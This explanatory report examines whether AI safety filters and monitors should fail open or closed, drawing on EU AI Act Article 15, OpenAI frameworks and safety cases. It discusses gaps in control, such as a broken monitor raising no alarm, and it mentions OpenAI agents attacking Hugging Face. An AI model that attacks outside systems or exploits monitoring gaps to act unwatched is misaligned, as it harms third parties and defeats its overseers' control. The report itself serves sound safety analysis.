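Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in the environment where they run. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this, but doesn't prescribe failing closed or set a limit on unscreened output. The retailer's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

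### Developers' frameworks and lost monitoring

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a system with High capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If one of those safeguards is a filter that fails open, an outage leaves the system running in a condition in which OpenAI wouldn't have released it. This is a strong reason for the filter to fail closed for the harms the framework covers.

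OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closer to addressing lost monitoring. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. The system works in stages, like Anthropic's. Small classifiers pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

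This resembles failing closed after a delay, since uncertainty leads to a pause. But the countdown starts with an alarm, and a broken monitor won't raise one. OpenAI's post doesn't say what happens to a run when the monitor itself stops. Because monitoring is compulsory, a strict reading would require staff to pause the run, but they would first have to notice the failure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so staff also have some incentive to carry on without it.

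In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that would make the pause automatic. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall and an alert that calls a member of staff and stops the run before it leads to harm. It also recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. Investigators could then review what happened while a monitor was down, if the system that writes the records was still working.

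The guidelines don't apply to models in public use. For those, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls as the model gains broader access. A filter outage in a public service therefore removes one of the system-level controls that OpenAI relies on more at that stage.

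Developers may eventually have to put such reasoning into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

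A safety case that cites only a filter's test results assumes that the filter always runs. If the service lets requests through unscreened when the filter fails, a developer claiming 99.9% recall would also need logs and fault-injection tests showing that the share of unscreened requests is far below the filter's miss rate of one in 1,000.
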